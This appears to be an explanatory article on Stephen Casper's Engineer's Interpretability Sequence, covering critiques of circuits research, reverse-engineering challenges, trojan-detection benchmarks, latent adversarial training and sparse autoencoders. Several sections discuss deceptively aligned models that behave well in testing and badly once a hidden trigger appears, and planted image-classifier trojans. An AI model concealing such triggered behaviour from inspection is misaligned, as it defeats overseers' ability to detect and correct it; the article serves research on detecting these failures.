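# Stephen Casper's Engineer's Interpretability Sequence and its later updates

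## What the 2023 posts argued, and the first replies

The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) is a series of essays about interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published its first twelve parts in February 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for people who work on AI safety. He complained that interpretability research, despite its volume, gave engineers very little they could use.

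A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that an automatic training process adjusts, so there are no written rules to look up. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network is doing. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse-engineer the computation itself. Neel Nanda, one of its best-known practitioners, told the podcast AXRP (2023), days before Casper's first post, that the core goal was to look at a finished network and "be really good at understanding what it does and why". Much of the work looks for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable task.

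Safety researchers had a particular reason to want interpretability. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs that testers think of, and a model with its own aims might behave well throughout testing and badly afterwards, which they call deceptive alignment. Someone who could read the model's computation might detect the bad behaviour without first finding an input that triggers it. In a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Casper counted interpretability among the few approaches that could characterise such hidden failures, including trojans. Trojans are behaviours that an attacker plants in a network and that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expressed a similar hope in 2025, writing that better interpretability could greatly improve our ability to set bounds on a model's possible errors.

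Casper was criticising his own field. He worked on interpretability and adversarial attacks under Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and in 2022 he had co-written *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 papers. He opened the series on 9 February 2023, under the username scasper, with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I*, which argued that interpretability research was "not very productive and may be on course to stay this way". He admitted the wording was bait. Parts II to VI criticise the field. Part VII sets a challenge for mechanistic researchers, VIII to X connect interpretability with deception, adversarial attacks and neighbouring subjects, XI proposes a research programme and XII summarises the series.

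### A standard taken from engineering

*EIS II* begins with a parable based on a 2015 incident in which users found that a Google image classifier was labelling black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers trying to fix it. Alice, a highly skilled mechanistic researcher, finds the neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. When a colleague edits the model accordingly, it starts labelling gorillas as human. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, sees hardly any black people in it, and suggests adding more, and retraining mostly fixes the problem.

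Casper argued that engineers should judge all classes of method by the same standard. A circuit diagram, a test-set score and a remark about biased data are all ways of learning something about a model, and an engineer should prefer whichever works best. He anticipated the objection that mechanistic work deserves special treatment because it might catch a deceptive model, and answered that many AI harms involve no deception and that other methods can address the ones that do.

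One reader countered that early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in every way except their promise, yet people judged them separately, and most are now glad they did. The analogy is fair, but it concerns whether to invest in a young technology. It doesn't justify overstating what the technology does today, which is mainly what grading on a single curve is meant to prevent.

In the third post, Casper turned the rule into a standard of evidence with three grades. Suppose a researcher generates a picture of what excites some neuron, and it looks like a dog. If she concludes that the neuron detects dogs, she is evaluating by intuition, which Casper said treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. Suppose she then runs images through the network and finds that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things. This is a real test, but it is weak and ad hoc, since a neuron that correlates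 with dogs could be doing something more complicated. Finally, suppose she deletes the neuron, and the network can no longer classify dogs, including dogs unlike those in its training data, but does as well as before on everything else. Casper accepted this third kind of evidence because the researcher has used the interpretation to do something.

He allowed three kinds of engineering task to count:

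- predicting how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs, for instance by finding a trojan's trigger;
- controlling the network through edits that the interpretation guides;
- throwing the network away and replacing it with something simpler, such as a short program, that does the same non-trivial job.

A tool has to be competitive on each, meaning at least as good as the appropriate baselines, which are the simpler or standard methods for the same task.

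Casper wanted to show how rarely papers met this standard without hand-picking bad ones, so he took all four papers accepted at the 2021 NeurIPS conference with "interpretability" in their titles. He judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. One claimed that its image maps were "obviously better" than rival maps, which was not obvious to him. The sample was small, and one of the papers dealt with decision trees rather than neural networks. Still, Casper also listed a 2021 paper of his own among those that had relied on proxy measures. A reader put forward causal scrubbing as a counterexample. This test swaps internal activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable, then measures how much of the behaviour survives. Casper agreed that it was highly valuable but said it had pitfalls.

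The fourth post applied the standard to saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected a model's answer. These methods need an input, and an engineer who already has one can run the model on it and see the result. Casper therefore expected them to be of little direct use for finding faults, though he thought that constraining saliency maps during training could make a network more robust.

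### Four faults in circuits research

The sixth post applied these criticisms to mechanistic interpretability, particularly to a line of papers running from Chris Olah and colleagues' 2017 work on feature visualisation to the 2022 work on language-model circuits. Casper thought at least one criticism applied to each paper, but not that all of them applied to every paper.

The first fault was cherry-picking. In feature visualisation, an algorithm adjusts an image until a chosen neuron fires strongly. The images at the top of the 2017 article show things that are easy to identify. Casper pointed readers to OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images, where those picked at random from a deep layer of a classifier are much less clear, and said that in his experience the unclear ones were typical. The article also presented a neuron whose images seemed to show cats, foxes and car hoods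 (Casper saw pool tables), and confirmed this reading with dataset examples, the real images to which the neuron responds most. This raised the question of why one wouldn't just use the dataset examples. In 2020, Borowski and colleagues had asked people to predict how neurons would respond, and people did better with the real images than with the generated ones.

A commenter defended visualisation. The 2017 article has a section comparing it with dataset examples, which includes cases where two neurons fire on similar photographs and only the synthetic images show that they respond to different things. Casper accepted that visualisation can add to dataset examples, and said he had never heard anyone call it better outright. He still thought a task-based test would have made a stronger case than a gallery. That seems right on the evidence he cited, since the method has a plausible use as a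 supplement but lost the one head-to-head comparison.

Cherry-picking is also a statistical problem, because a large network contains so many possible subnetworks that a researcher who looks through enough of them will find some that seem to have a neat explanation. Casper objected that Olah and colleagues' 2020 article on circuits did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) later raised a similar concern, citing a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" brain activity because they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

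The second fault Casper found was that the researchers used toy tasks. They explained how small networks, or small parts of networks, did things that a person could program in a few lines. Casper complained that they did not explain how they had picked those tasks, so they might have tried several and reported the one that worked. He also thought the easy tasks were misleading, because people use deep learning for problems they cannot write a program for. A method that works only where the program is obvious does not address the difficult part.

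### The indirect-object circuit

Casper's best-known target is *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, finishes sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to somebody. The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They said they chose this task because it was linguistically meaningful and because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". This answers Casper's complaint that researchers don't explain their choice of task, but the second reason tends to confirm his suspicion that they choose tasks that are easy to interpret.

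The published rule is to list the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), drop every name that occurs more than once (John), and output the one left (Mary). Wang and colleagues traced these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one word position to another. Some of the 26 detect that "John" has already appeared. Others pass that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name into the output. The researchers tested whether this circuit could do the task alone, whether it included everything the model used, and whether it included anything unnecessary. They reported that it failed the hardest of these tests.

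The rule fails, however, when a sentence repeats both names, because it drops both and has none left to output. A model that still answers such sentences correctly cannot be following the three steps.

Success on those sentences would refute the rule as a general account of the model. It would be much weaker evidence against the 26-head circuit, because Wang and colleagues both derived and measured the circuit on 15 sentence templates with two names each. The circuit could be real even if the three-step summary of it is too simple.

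Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran this test in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They repeated Mary's name by inserting a remark that she was happy, just before John hands over the drink. GPT-2 small still predicts Mary with about 89 per cent confidence. A third version mentions Mary three times. The table gives the average margin by which the right name outscored the wrong one, for the whole model and then for the circuit alone, measured in logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities).

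| Sentence type | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Both names repeated | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On sentences that its own rule cannot handle, the circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test a circuit alone, which is to overwrite everything outside it with average values. Here, this cuts every route to the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John", so the circuit always suppresses John, however often Mary appears. In the intact model, one of the key heads divides its attention between the two repeated names. The finding is very close to Casper's warning in his fifth post that a subnetwork that performs a task in isolation may not be performing it inside the network.

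The same experiments also count in favour of the original work. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new sentences, they found all the original heads again, with some extra connections (the overlap in connections was 92 per cent for the first variant and 85 per cent for the second). *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the circuit reappears in the larger GPT-2 medium, and that part of it is a more general mechanism for copying one item from a list of options. So Wang and colleagues found real heads that the model reuses, but the neat rule describes what those heads do on only one kind of sentence, which supports Casper's suspicion of explanations that come easily on convenient tasks.

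Researchers have kept returning to the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because it "has the right shape", with single-word answers that are easy to score and earlier circuit findings to compare against. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether the circuit also explains the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on 640 of that study's 60,000 prompts, about one per cent. A circuit that always gave the right answer would therefore agree with the model about 99 per cent of the time but explain none of the errors that Casper's engineer is looking for.

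### Expert labour and competitive use

The third fault Casper found in circuits research was that it depended on expert labour. He split the work into proposing a hypothesis about what a network computes and testing it. Causal scrubbing and similar methods could help with testing, but he saw proposing hypotheses as the bottleneck. In the fifth post, *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, he compared it to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification, which has a long literature and scales badly. He argued that researchers had succeeded so far by picking problems where the program was easy to guess, and concluded that automating hypothesis generation was the only mechanistic work the safety community should prioritise.

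A commenter on the fifth post thought the link to program synthesis was possible but far from obvious, and pointed out that solving toy problems has often led to scientific theories that worked on real ones. Casper agreed with the general point but said that six years of circuits work had shown no clear trend towards competitive engineering. Another commenter, on the sixth post, thought requiring full automation set the bar slightly too high, and that it would be enough for human effort to grow much more slowly than the network, for example with the logarithm of its size.

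Later developments have supported that second reply, though for a reason neither side had stressed. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) reports that by November 2025 AI models such as Claude and Gemini were already carrying out interpretability research on instruction, and that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. The objection about expert labour is therefore weaker than it was. The question of what makes an explanation trustworthy, the subject of Casper's third post, matters more when machines can produce explanations in bulk.

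Casper cared most about the last fault, which was that mechanistic research had produced no competitive tools. He asked readers how impressed they would be if circuits researchers announced certain practical feats, then pointed out that other methods had already achieved them. He thought Wang and colleagues had come closest, because removing their circuit harmed the model's performance on the task, though the circuit did not explain all of that performance. He found all the papers' cases for their hypotheses fairly compelling, but wished the researchers had used those hypotheses for debugging or planting trojans.

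### The charge of isolation

In the fifth post, Casper argued that tools were scarce partly because the safety community's interpretability researchers were cut off from the rest of the field. He had heard them advise newcomers to start on projects rather than read much of the literature. Only one of the 21 topics in *Toward Transparent AI* was circuits, and only four consisted in significant part of the safety community's own work.

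His longest example was superposition. Networks seem to represent more features, or properties of the input, than they have neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues brought the idea into safety research between 2017 and 2020 under the names "polysemanticity" and "superposition". Machine-learning researchers had been studying what they called entangled representations since at least 2012, and had a sizeable literature on disentangling them. Arora and colleagues had used the term "superposition" in 2016 for words with several meanings. Casper noted that Olah's group knew of this literature and that its 2022 paper discussed related work more thoroughly, but he thought the new vocabulary had left two groups of researchers working on the same problem under different names.

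Some readers agreed strongly, and one added that causal scrubbing seemed to overlap with earlier work by Geiger, Icard and Potts on causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple model faithfully summarises a complicated one. A reader who disagreed voted the post down because reframing old ideas can be valuable in itself. Casper's evidence establishes the overlap well, but it does not show that overlooking earlier work held back the safety community. He named no result that it would have reached sooner by reading more, and the older literature had not solved the problem either.

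The gap has narrowed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has Casper, Nanda and Geiger among its co-authors, along with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and Northeastern. Later that year, Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Anthropic had helped to organise. Potts reported that people in the field still met with responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal, even as their success stories multiplied.

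### Whether effort should move

Casper wanted exploratory research to continue, but as a smaller share of interpretability work. Engineers explore and play with toy models all the time, he wrote. He wanted researchers to say plainly when they were exploring and to be able to explain how the work might lead to something practical. He suggested that if the explanation depended on a step nobody was working on, perhaps somebody should work on it.

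Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied under the first post that useful tools might be missing for several reasons. Researchers might have a clear plan whose other components did not exist yet, in which case the lack of tools was no cause for alarm. They might have only a rough sense that this sort of work had to help, which he thought was very common and found somewhat worrying because it could misdirect a lot of effort. Or they might be in the field for the interest, the status or the salary. Casper asked whether anyone had written down a plan of the first kind. Nanda gave superposition as an example, saying that Anthropic's team worked on it because understanding it was an important part of making sense of circuits in language models. Lawrence Chan agreed that superposition almost entirely blocked the standard approach of treating features as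 directions in a network's activations.

This is the best of the early replies because it identifies an obstacle and what removing it should make possible. But it also makes the charge of isolation harder to answer, because if superposition was the obstacle, it was odd to pass over a decade of papers on entanglement.

Others made a broader case for patience. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, an earlier forum post, had argued that the bottleneck was the lack of any good understanding at all, so people should mostly not worry about scale while learning to understand small pieces. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described small pieces as an "epistemic foundation" but conceded that it was a struggle to build up from them to large networks. A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a related critique from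 August 2023, asked how Galileo could have justified astronomy by its practical uses.

The lack of tools by early 2023 was weak evidence that the approach could not work, because it was still early to expect them. Rather few people had worked on it for most of the six years Casper cited. He wrote in the first post that interest surged only in 2022, and several of the organisations he mentioned were a year or two old at most.

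Besides that record, he gave Filan three reasons for shifting effort towards applications. If powerful AI might arrive soon, more people should be building tools that work now. Most of the safety community's effort was going to basic understanding, so a push towards the middle would help. And applications show whether a field is making progress, which exploration by itself does not. Someone who expects circuits research to produce useful results eventually can accept all three. The second is the least well supported, since he offered no count of people or money, but his critics hardly disputed it. Greenblatt thought it plausible that too much effort was already going into interpretability at the margin, and the commenter who invoked Galileo conceded that junior researchers were probably overweighting it.

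By December 2023 the two camps had moved somewhat closer. In a published dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic still held that current work explained too little of what models do to be useful. But the sceptic counted recent results from dictionary learning, a technique for separating superposed features, in the field's favour. A more optimistic participant wanted projects that took a real problem, such as why models refuse requests or hallucinate, and used the explanation to change the behaviour.

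## Two reverse-engineering puzzles and the research Casper proposed

Casper had complained that circuits researchers chose their own easy tasks, so in the seventh post he set them two puzzles. For each, he invented a secret rule for labelling inputs, trained a small network on the labels and published the network without the rule. A solver had to recover the rule as a program and explain, with evidence, how the network worked. These were still toy problems, but he thought a solution would be the first mechanistic explanation of a network whose task the researchers had not chosen. He and Nanda offered $1,500 to charity as the prize.

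Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked on both puzzles at a hackathon. They needed about 24 working hours for each, and Heimersheim then spent a few more days on tests and the write-up.

### The image puzzle

One network sorts small pictures of handwritten digits into class 0 and class 1. Its labels match those given by Casper's rule on 95.6 per cent of test images. As a hint, Casper published a picture of a handwritten "1".

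Heimersheim and Hobbhahn studied the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. When they reduced its activity to two dimensions and plotted it, the images fell along the two arms of a V, with class 0 at the corner. The hint picture lay at the far end of one arm. The most extreme image on the other arm was a zero, which didn't help them, but the hint picture with black and white swapped fitted that arm perfectly. They found that 48 neurons detect the "1", 31 detect its inverse and 121 do nothing. The network answers 1 if either group of detectors fires strongly enough, and 0 otherwise.

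To write this as a formula, let x be the brightness of a pixel in the image, from 0 to 1, and t the brightness of the same pixel in the template "1". The score

s = Σ x(t − ½)

is high for images like the template and low for images like its inverse. The recovered rule answers 0 when s falls in a middle band and 1 on either side of it. It agrees with the network on 96.2 per cent of images.

Casper's secret rule used a distance instead. It added up the differences D = Σ|x − t|, then labelled an image 1 if D was small or large and 0 if it was in between. The two rules are the same for a black-and-white template. Where the template is black (t = 0), |x − t| is just x, and where it is white (t = 1), it is 1 − x. The expression t − 2x(t − ½) gives the right value in both cases, so adding up over all the pixels gives

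D = Σt − 2s.

Since Σt is fixed, D falls steadily as s rises, so a middle band of s corresponds to a middle band of D. Real digits have some grey pixels, but the equation fails only at pixels that are grey in both the image and the template.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then tested the mechanism. Disabling the inverse detectors reduced the network's accuracy to chance on images like the inverse and barely changed it on images like the "1". Disabling the "1" detectors did the opposite. Under causal scrubbing, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's answers stayed the same.

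In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. Several other people had got stuck on the puzzles, and he had expected them to remain unsolved for longer. But he regretted giving the hint, because it had let one person find the secret rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic interpretability. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. That is hard to know, since the picture was a large part of the secret and plotting it gave them the idea. But the hint didn't reveal what individual neurons do, so their account of the mechanism is stronger evidence for mechanistic interpretability than their recovery of the rule.

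### The transformer puzzle

The other network is a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of the networks behind language models. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, x and y, and answers 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs. His secret program keeps a running score, starting at zero:

- add 3 if x² is less than 200√y;
- subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x;
- round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5 and add the result to the score;
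- if x + y is less than 133 and the score is now below −3, add 5.5.

The answer is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise. When x is 30, for example, the answer is 0 up to y = 20 and 1 from y = 21 onwards. On a grid with a row for each x, the conditions produce two curves and a diagonal line, and the remainder step adds irregular horizontal bars.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained most of the network's behaviour without recovering this program. The attention heads carry information about x and y to the position where the network works out its answer, in amounts that normally depend on the input. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fixed those amounts at their averages. The network still gave its usual answer on 92.9 per cent of pairs, and this frozen version was much easier to analyse. They found that it looks up two numbers for x and two for y, adds them in pairs, and answers 1 only if both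 sums pass a threshold:

a(x) + b(y) > α AND c(x) + d(y) > β.

Each sum acts as a filter on the grid, and the neurons after the attention step do little more than combine the two filters. The functions a, b, c and d are lists of learned numbers, with no formula behind them. The lists reproduce 97.9 per cent of the frozen network's answers and 91.5 per cent of the full network's. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied causal scrubbing to the full network, its accuracy on the pairs was still 94.1 per cent, compared with 98.6 per cent without it.

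They concluded that the network had memorised the shapes on the grid in compressed form and filled the gaps between its training examples. It had never learned the squares and roots, so nobody could find them in its weights. They did not see this as a loss, because they wanted to understand the network and didn't expect the secret program to improve their predictions of its behaviour. It seems that it would, since by their own figures the program agrees with the network on 98.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 91.5 per cent for the four lists, though the program cannot predict where the network goes wrong.

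Casper declared the puzzle solved "with an asterisk". He could have insisted on the program, but thought the solution too thorough to reject. The solution strengthened his doubt that networks learn programs at all. He suspected that years of convenient examples had encouraged people to believe they do, and pointed to theoretical work that suggests they don't. If large networks mostly interpolate between examples, he argued, researchers should expect little from trying to explain them thoroughly in human terms. One tiny network is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, particularly since the image network had learned something equivalent to its secret rule.

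### A rival explanation

Casper wanted to know why the transformer had learned the irregular bars very well but made its mistakes near the curved boundaries. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a later forum post, offers a partial answer. It disputes the idea that the network had no coherent algorithm. The post analyzes the grid row by row and finds that every row either is all 0s, is all 1s, or switches between them once or twice. Anyone who knows a row's pattern and its switching points can fill it in without the secret program.

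The author argued that the network builds the rows from a few kinds of neuron. Some push the output towards 1, either across the whole row or near its right-hand end, while others push it towards 0 near one end. Four neurons, deliberately chosen from 1,024, match the network's answer on 98.7 per cent of pairs when the others are switched off.

The rival analysis also found that attention contributes to the network's output, whereas Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected its variation to be basically noise. With the other heads frozen, letting head 2 vary raised agreement with the full network from 92.9 to 97.1 per cent, and letting head 4 vary too raised it to 98.9 per cent. The author hypothesised that these heads carry imperfect information about y. A simple statistical readout taken after the attention step recovered x every time but y only 78 per cent of the time. This would explain Casper's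 observation, because a network with exact information about the row but imprecise information about the position within it would get the bars right and blur the switching points.

The two explanations overlap more than they appear to. Once x is fixed, each of Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's conditions becomes a threshold on a number that depends on y. If that number mostly rises or mostly falls as y increases, each condition gives the row a switching point, much as the row-painting neurons do. The explanations differ about attention, where the evidence for the rival explanation is better because restoring two of the eight heads recovers nearly all the lost agreement.

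Agreement scores can't show that either mechanism is the one the network uses. Casper's program scores 98.6 per cent even though, according to Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, the network does not contain it. There are about 45 billion ways to choose four neurons from 1,024, so one impressive set is weak evidence. The author could also sort all the strongly active neurons into five similar-looking families, which is stronger evidence.

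The author acknowledged that if the new explanation was right and the old one wrong, causal scrubbing had failed to catch the error. As an alternative check, the author set a transformer's weights by hand so that it carried out a similar algorithm. This shows that the algorithm can do the task but, as the author conceded, not that the trained network uses it. Casper found the new case compelling and offered another $500 for charity. A better way to choose between the explanations would be to apply Casper's own engineering standard and use each one to predict the network's mistakes, or to edit one row without disturbing the others.

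### Deception as a debugging problem

The rest of the series covers what Casper wanted researchers to build. *EIS VIII* considers deceptive alignment from the position of an engineer who already has a suspect model. The usual definition says that a deceptive model is trying to stop anyone from changing its goals. For debugging, Casper thought this motive mattered less than two practical facts, which also apply to trojans: a trigger that is hard to find during development sets off the bad behaviour, and the model probably contains a good deal of machinery for carrying it out.

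Casper borrowed an example from alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves perfectly until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor during testing. Ordinary testing would never expose the problem, but examining or altering the model's internals might.

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, accepted the comparison for sudden betrayals of this kind but thought it had gaps. People who search for a trojan in an image classifier can ask what makes the model answer "goose", but nobody has an equally clear description of what deception would look like in a complicated model. Many trojan detectors also depend on statistical traces left by poisoned training data, and deception that arose from the model's normal reasoning might leave none. A deceptive model might also do harm gradually, without any single trigger. Casper agreed with most of this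 and added the point about gradual harm to his post. He regarded knowing what deception looks like as a separate problem from finding what triggers it. This separation is reasonable, but it means that a good trojan detector would solve only part of the problem.

His preferred remedy was latent adversarial training, which Jermyn had described in 2022. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and trains it to behave well on them, so it can't help if nobody can find the input. Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the model's internal activations instead. Casper explained it to Filan by imagining that a single neuron detects the factors of RSA-2048 and sets off the bad behaviour. The training process can switch that neuron on directly, without anyone having to factor the number or know what the neuron means. The model then acts as if it were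 hallucinating the trigger, and training adjusts the weights until the bad behaviour stops.

Filan objected that almost any output is right in some circumstances. Training a model never to do something, whatever it "hallucinates", could also remove the behaviour where there is a good reason for it, and telling the cases apart seems to require the understanding that the method was meant to do without. Casper answered that the method does depend on being able to recognise failure. Someone who can do that could in principle filter the outputs instead, but having people check everything is too slow, so he wanted training as an additional safeguard.

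In the eleventh post, Casper proposed a way to test the idea. Language models learn to produce some ordinary phrases that never occur in their training data. A researcher could pick a set of these phrases and train the model not to produce them, even when its activations are perturbed. He considered this technically the same problem as removing deception, since in both cases the training data encourage a behaviour without containing examples of it.

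### Attacks, and features that people cannot see

Latent adversarial training is part of the ninth post's wider argument that studying interpretability and studying attacks on models are inseparable. Casper noted that training a network to resist attacks tends to make it easier to interpret, and that some methods for making networks more interpretable also make them harder to attack. If an interpretation helps someone design a successful attack, that is good evidence that the interpretation has captured something real. An attack that people can recognise, such as an object that makes a classifier fail whenever it appears, is itself a useful interpretation.

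He drew a gloomier conclusion from a different kind of attack, in which changes too small for people to see make image classifiers fail. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such changes merely exploit flaws. They altered images so that a classifier assigned each one to a wrong class, then relabelled the images with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, yet networks trained on the relabelled images did surprisingly well on ordinary ones, so the invisible changes must carry real information about the classes. Nakkiran later constructed changes that seemed to be pure flaws, but only by adding a special requirement to the search. Casper concluded that image networks rely on useful patterns that people can't perceive, so an explanation in intuitive terms may never be complete.

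One of his supporting arguments was weaker. Anthropic's researchers had found that toy networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features, which suggests that attacks are a side effect of superposition. Casper replied that deep, narrow networks should then be more vulnerable than shallow, wide ones, but another study had found the opposite. A commenter saw no reason to expect more superposition in the narrow networks if both kinds had the same number of neurons and learned the same features. The relabelling experiment doesn't depend on this dispute, but it doesn't show that the patterns are impossible to explain. Filan pointed out that a pattern in mathematics can look random until somebody finds a readable proof. Casper agreed that people might explain these patterns in less familiar terms, though he expected this to need a lot of automation.

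He also wanted networks that were easier to interpret from the start. A modular network has parts that specialise, so a researcher can study them separately, and compressing a network removes parts that contribute nothing. In the image puzzle, for example, compression could have removed 121 of the 200 neurons in the network's last hidden layer before anybody began to interpret them. Casper told Filan that such methods usually reduce performance somewhat, and that few people had studied how well they work together.

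In the eleventh post, Casper therefore asked for "a toolbox – not a silver bullet". Besides latent adversarial training and the automatic translation of networks into programs, he wanted benchmarks, experiments that combine existing tools, and searches for faults in systems that people use. He thought a verified fault in such a system was as good a proof of a tool's value as any, and might also persuade regulators to require audits.

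### The trojan benchmark

Casper had already begun work on the benchmarks. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans, four of each of three types, in an image classifier and measured whether interpretability tools helped people find the triggers. Planted faults are useful because the experimenters know the right answer.

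| Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| A patch added to the image | A smiley emoji makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A change of visual style | A jelly-bean texture makes a piggy bank a "ruler" | 82–100% |
| An object already in the photograph | A fork makes the image a "cicada" | 31–43% |

They first tried 16 saliency methods, most of which struggled to beat a simple edge detector even on images that contained the patch. The main test used nine methods that generate images of what might trigger a given answer. Each supplied ten images per trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. With the best single method, people chose correctly 49 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. No method revealed the style triggers. Showing people the images from all nine methods together worked better still, but not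 by a statistically significant margin.

The three methods that Casper and colleagues picked as best all came from his own group, one from earlier work and two new. That was a good reason to invite outside competitors, though it doesn't invalidate the ranking. The participants knew nothing about the tools. In one case, most chose "bowl" for an image that resembled spaghetti in front of grey stripes, and Casper told Filan that he would probably have recognised the stripes as the prongs of a fork. He thought the scores were probably a minimum for what experts could do. But trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be easier to find than ordinary faults.

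*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of opening Casper's benchmark to others. Yun's team beat the 49 per cent record by refining one of Casper's image generators. Entrants also had to identify four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) by any method. Of the five entries, two identified all four, two identified three and one identified only the spoon. Across the original study and the competition, methods had helped people find every patch trigger and every natural-object trigger. The style triggers remained hard to find, although they worked more reliably than the natural-object triggers.

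This is progress by Casper's standard, because people used the tools to find faults they did not already know. But the entrants knew which wrong answer each trigger produced, and Steiner had said this information would be missing in a search for deception. Both perfect entries also compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson's method ranked concepts by how much more strongly they affected the trojaned network than a normal classifier. An engineer who suspects a new model of deception may have no clean copy to compare it with. The winning methods generated images or tested concepts, and none of them reverse-engineered a circuit. The competition therefore supports Casper's case for practical benchmarks, but it does not show that mechanistic explanations help people do well on them.

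## The May 2024 forecasts about Anthropic's sparse autoencoder paper

By 2024, Anthropic's researchers had a promising tool for dealing with superposition, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and were preparing a new paper about it. On 5 May, Casper published ten forecasts of what the paper would do. The paper appeared on 21 May, and he compared it with his forecasts the same day.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

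Each layer of a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, x. Because of superposition, no single number means much on its own. But each feature may have its own direction in the space of possible lists, and only a few features are likely to be present at any one token. An SAE is a second, much simpler network trained to approximate x as a sum of a few such directions from a large dictionary.

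The first half of the SAE, the encoder, works out how active each feature i is:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned list of numbers and cᵢ a learned constant. The product eᵢ · x is large when x points the same way as eᵢ, and any feature whose total comes out negative is switched off. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to their activity, plus a constant b:

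x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a great many tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction of x less accurate. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ, without changing the reconstruction.

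An SAE is trained without a preset list of concepts. Researchers work out what a feature stands for afterwards, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

### What Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's researchers had already found meaningful features in a one-layer toy model, but it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a model that people actually used. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied them to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. The researchers trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in x. In the largest SAE, 65 per cent of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about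 12 million live features.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Another responded to errors in computer code, such as misspelt variable names and division by zero, but ignored typing mistakes in English prose. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons by asking a larger Claude model to explain each one and predict its activity. The features were significantly more interpretable on average.

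Anthropic's researchers used steering to test whether a feature affected behaviour. They split the model's activations, x, into the SAE's reconstruction and the part it had missed. They then set one feature to a chosen value, added the missing part back and continued running the model. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Turning up the code-error feature made Claude invent error messages for correct code. Turning it down made Claude rewrite a faulty program without the bug, though only with a particular prompt.

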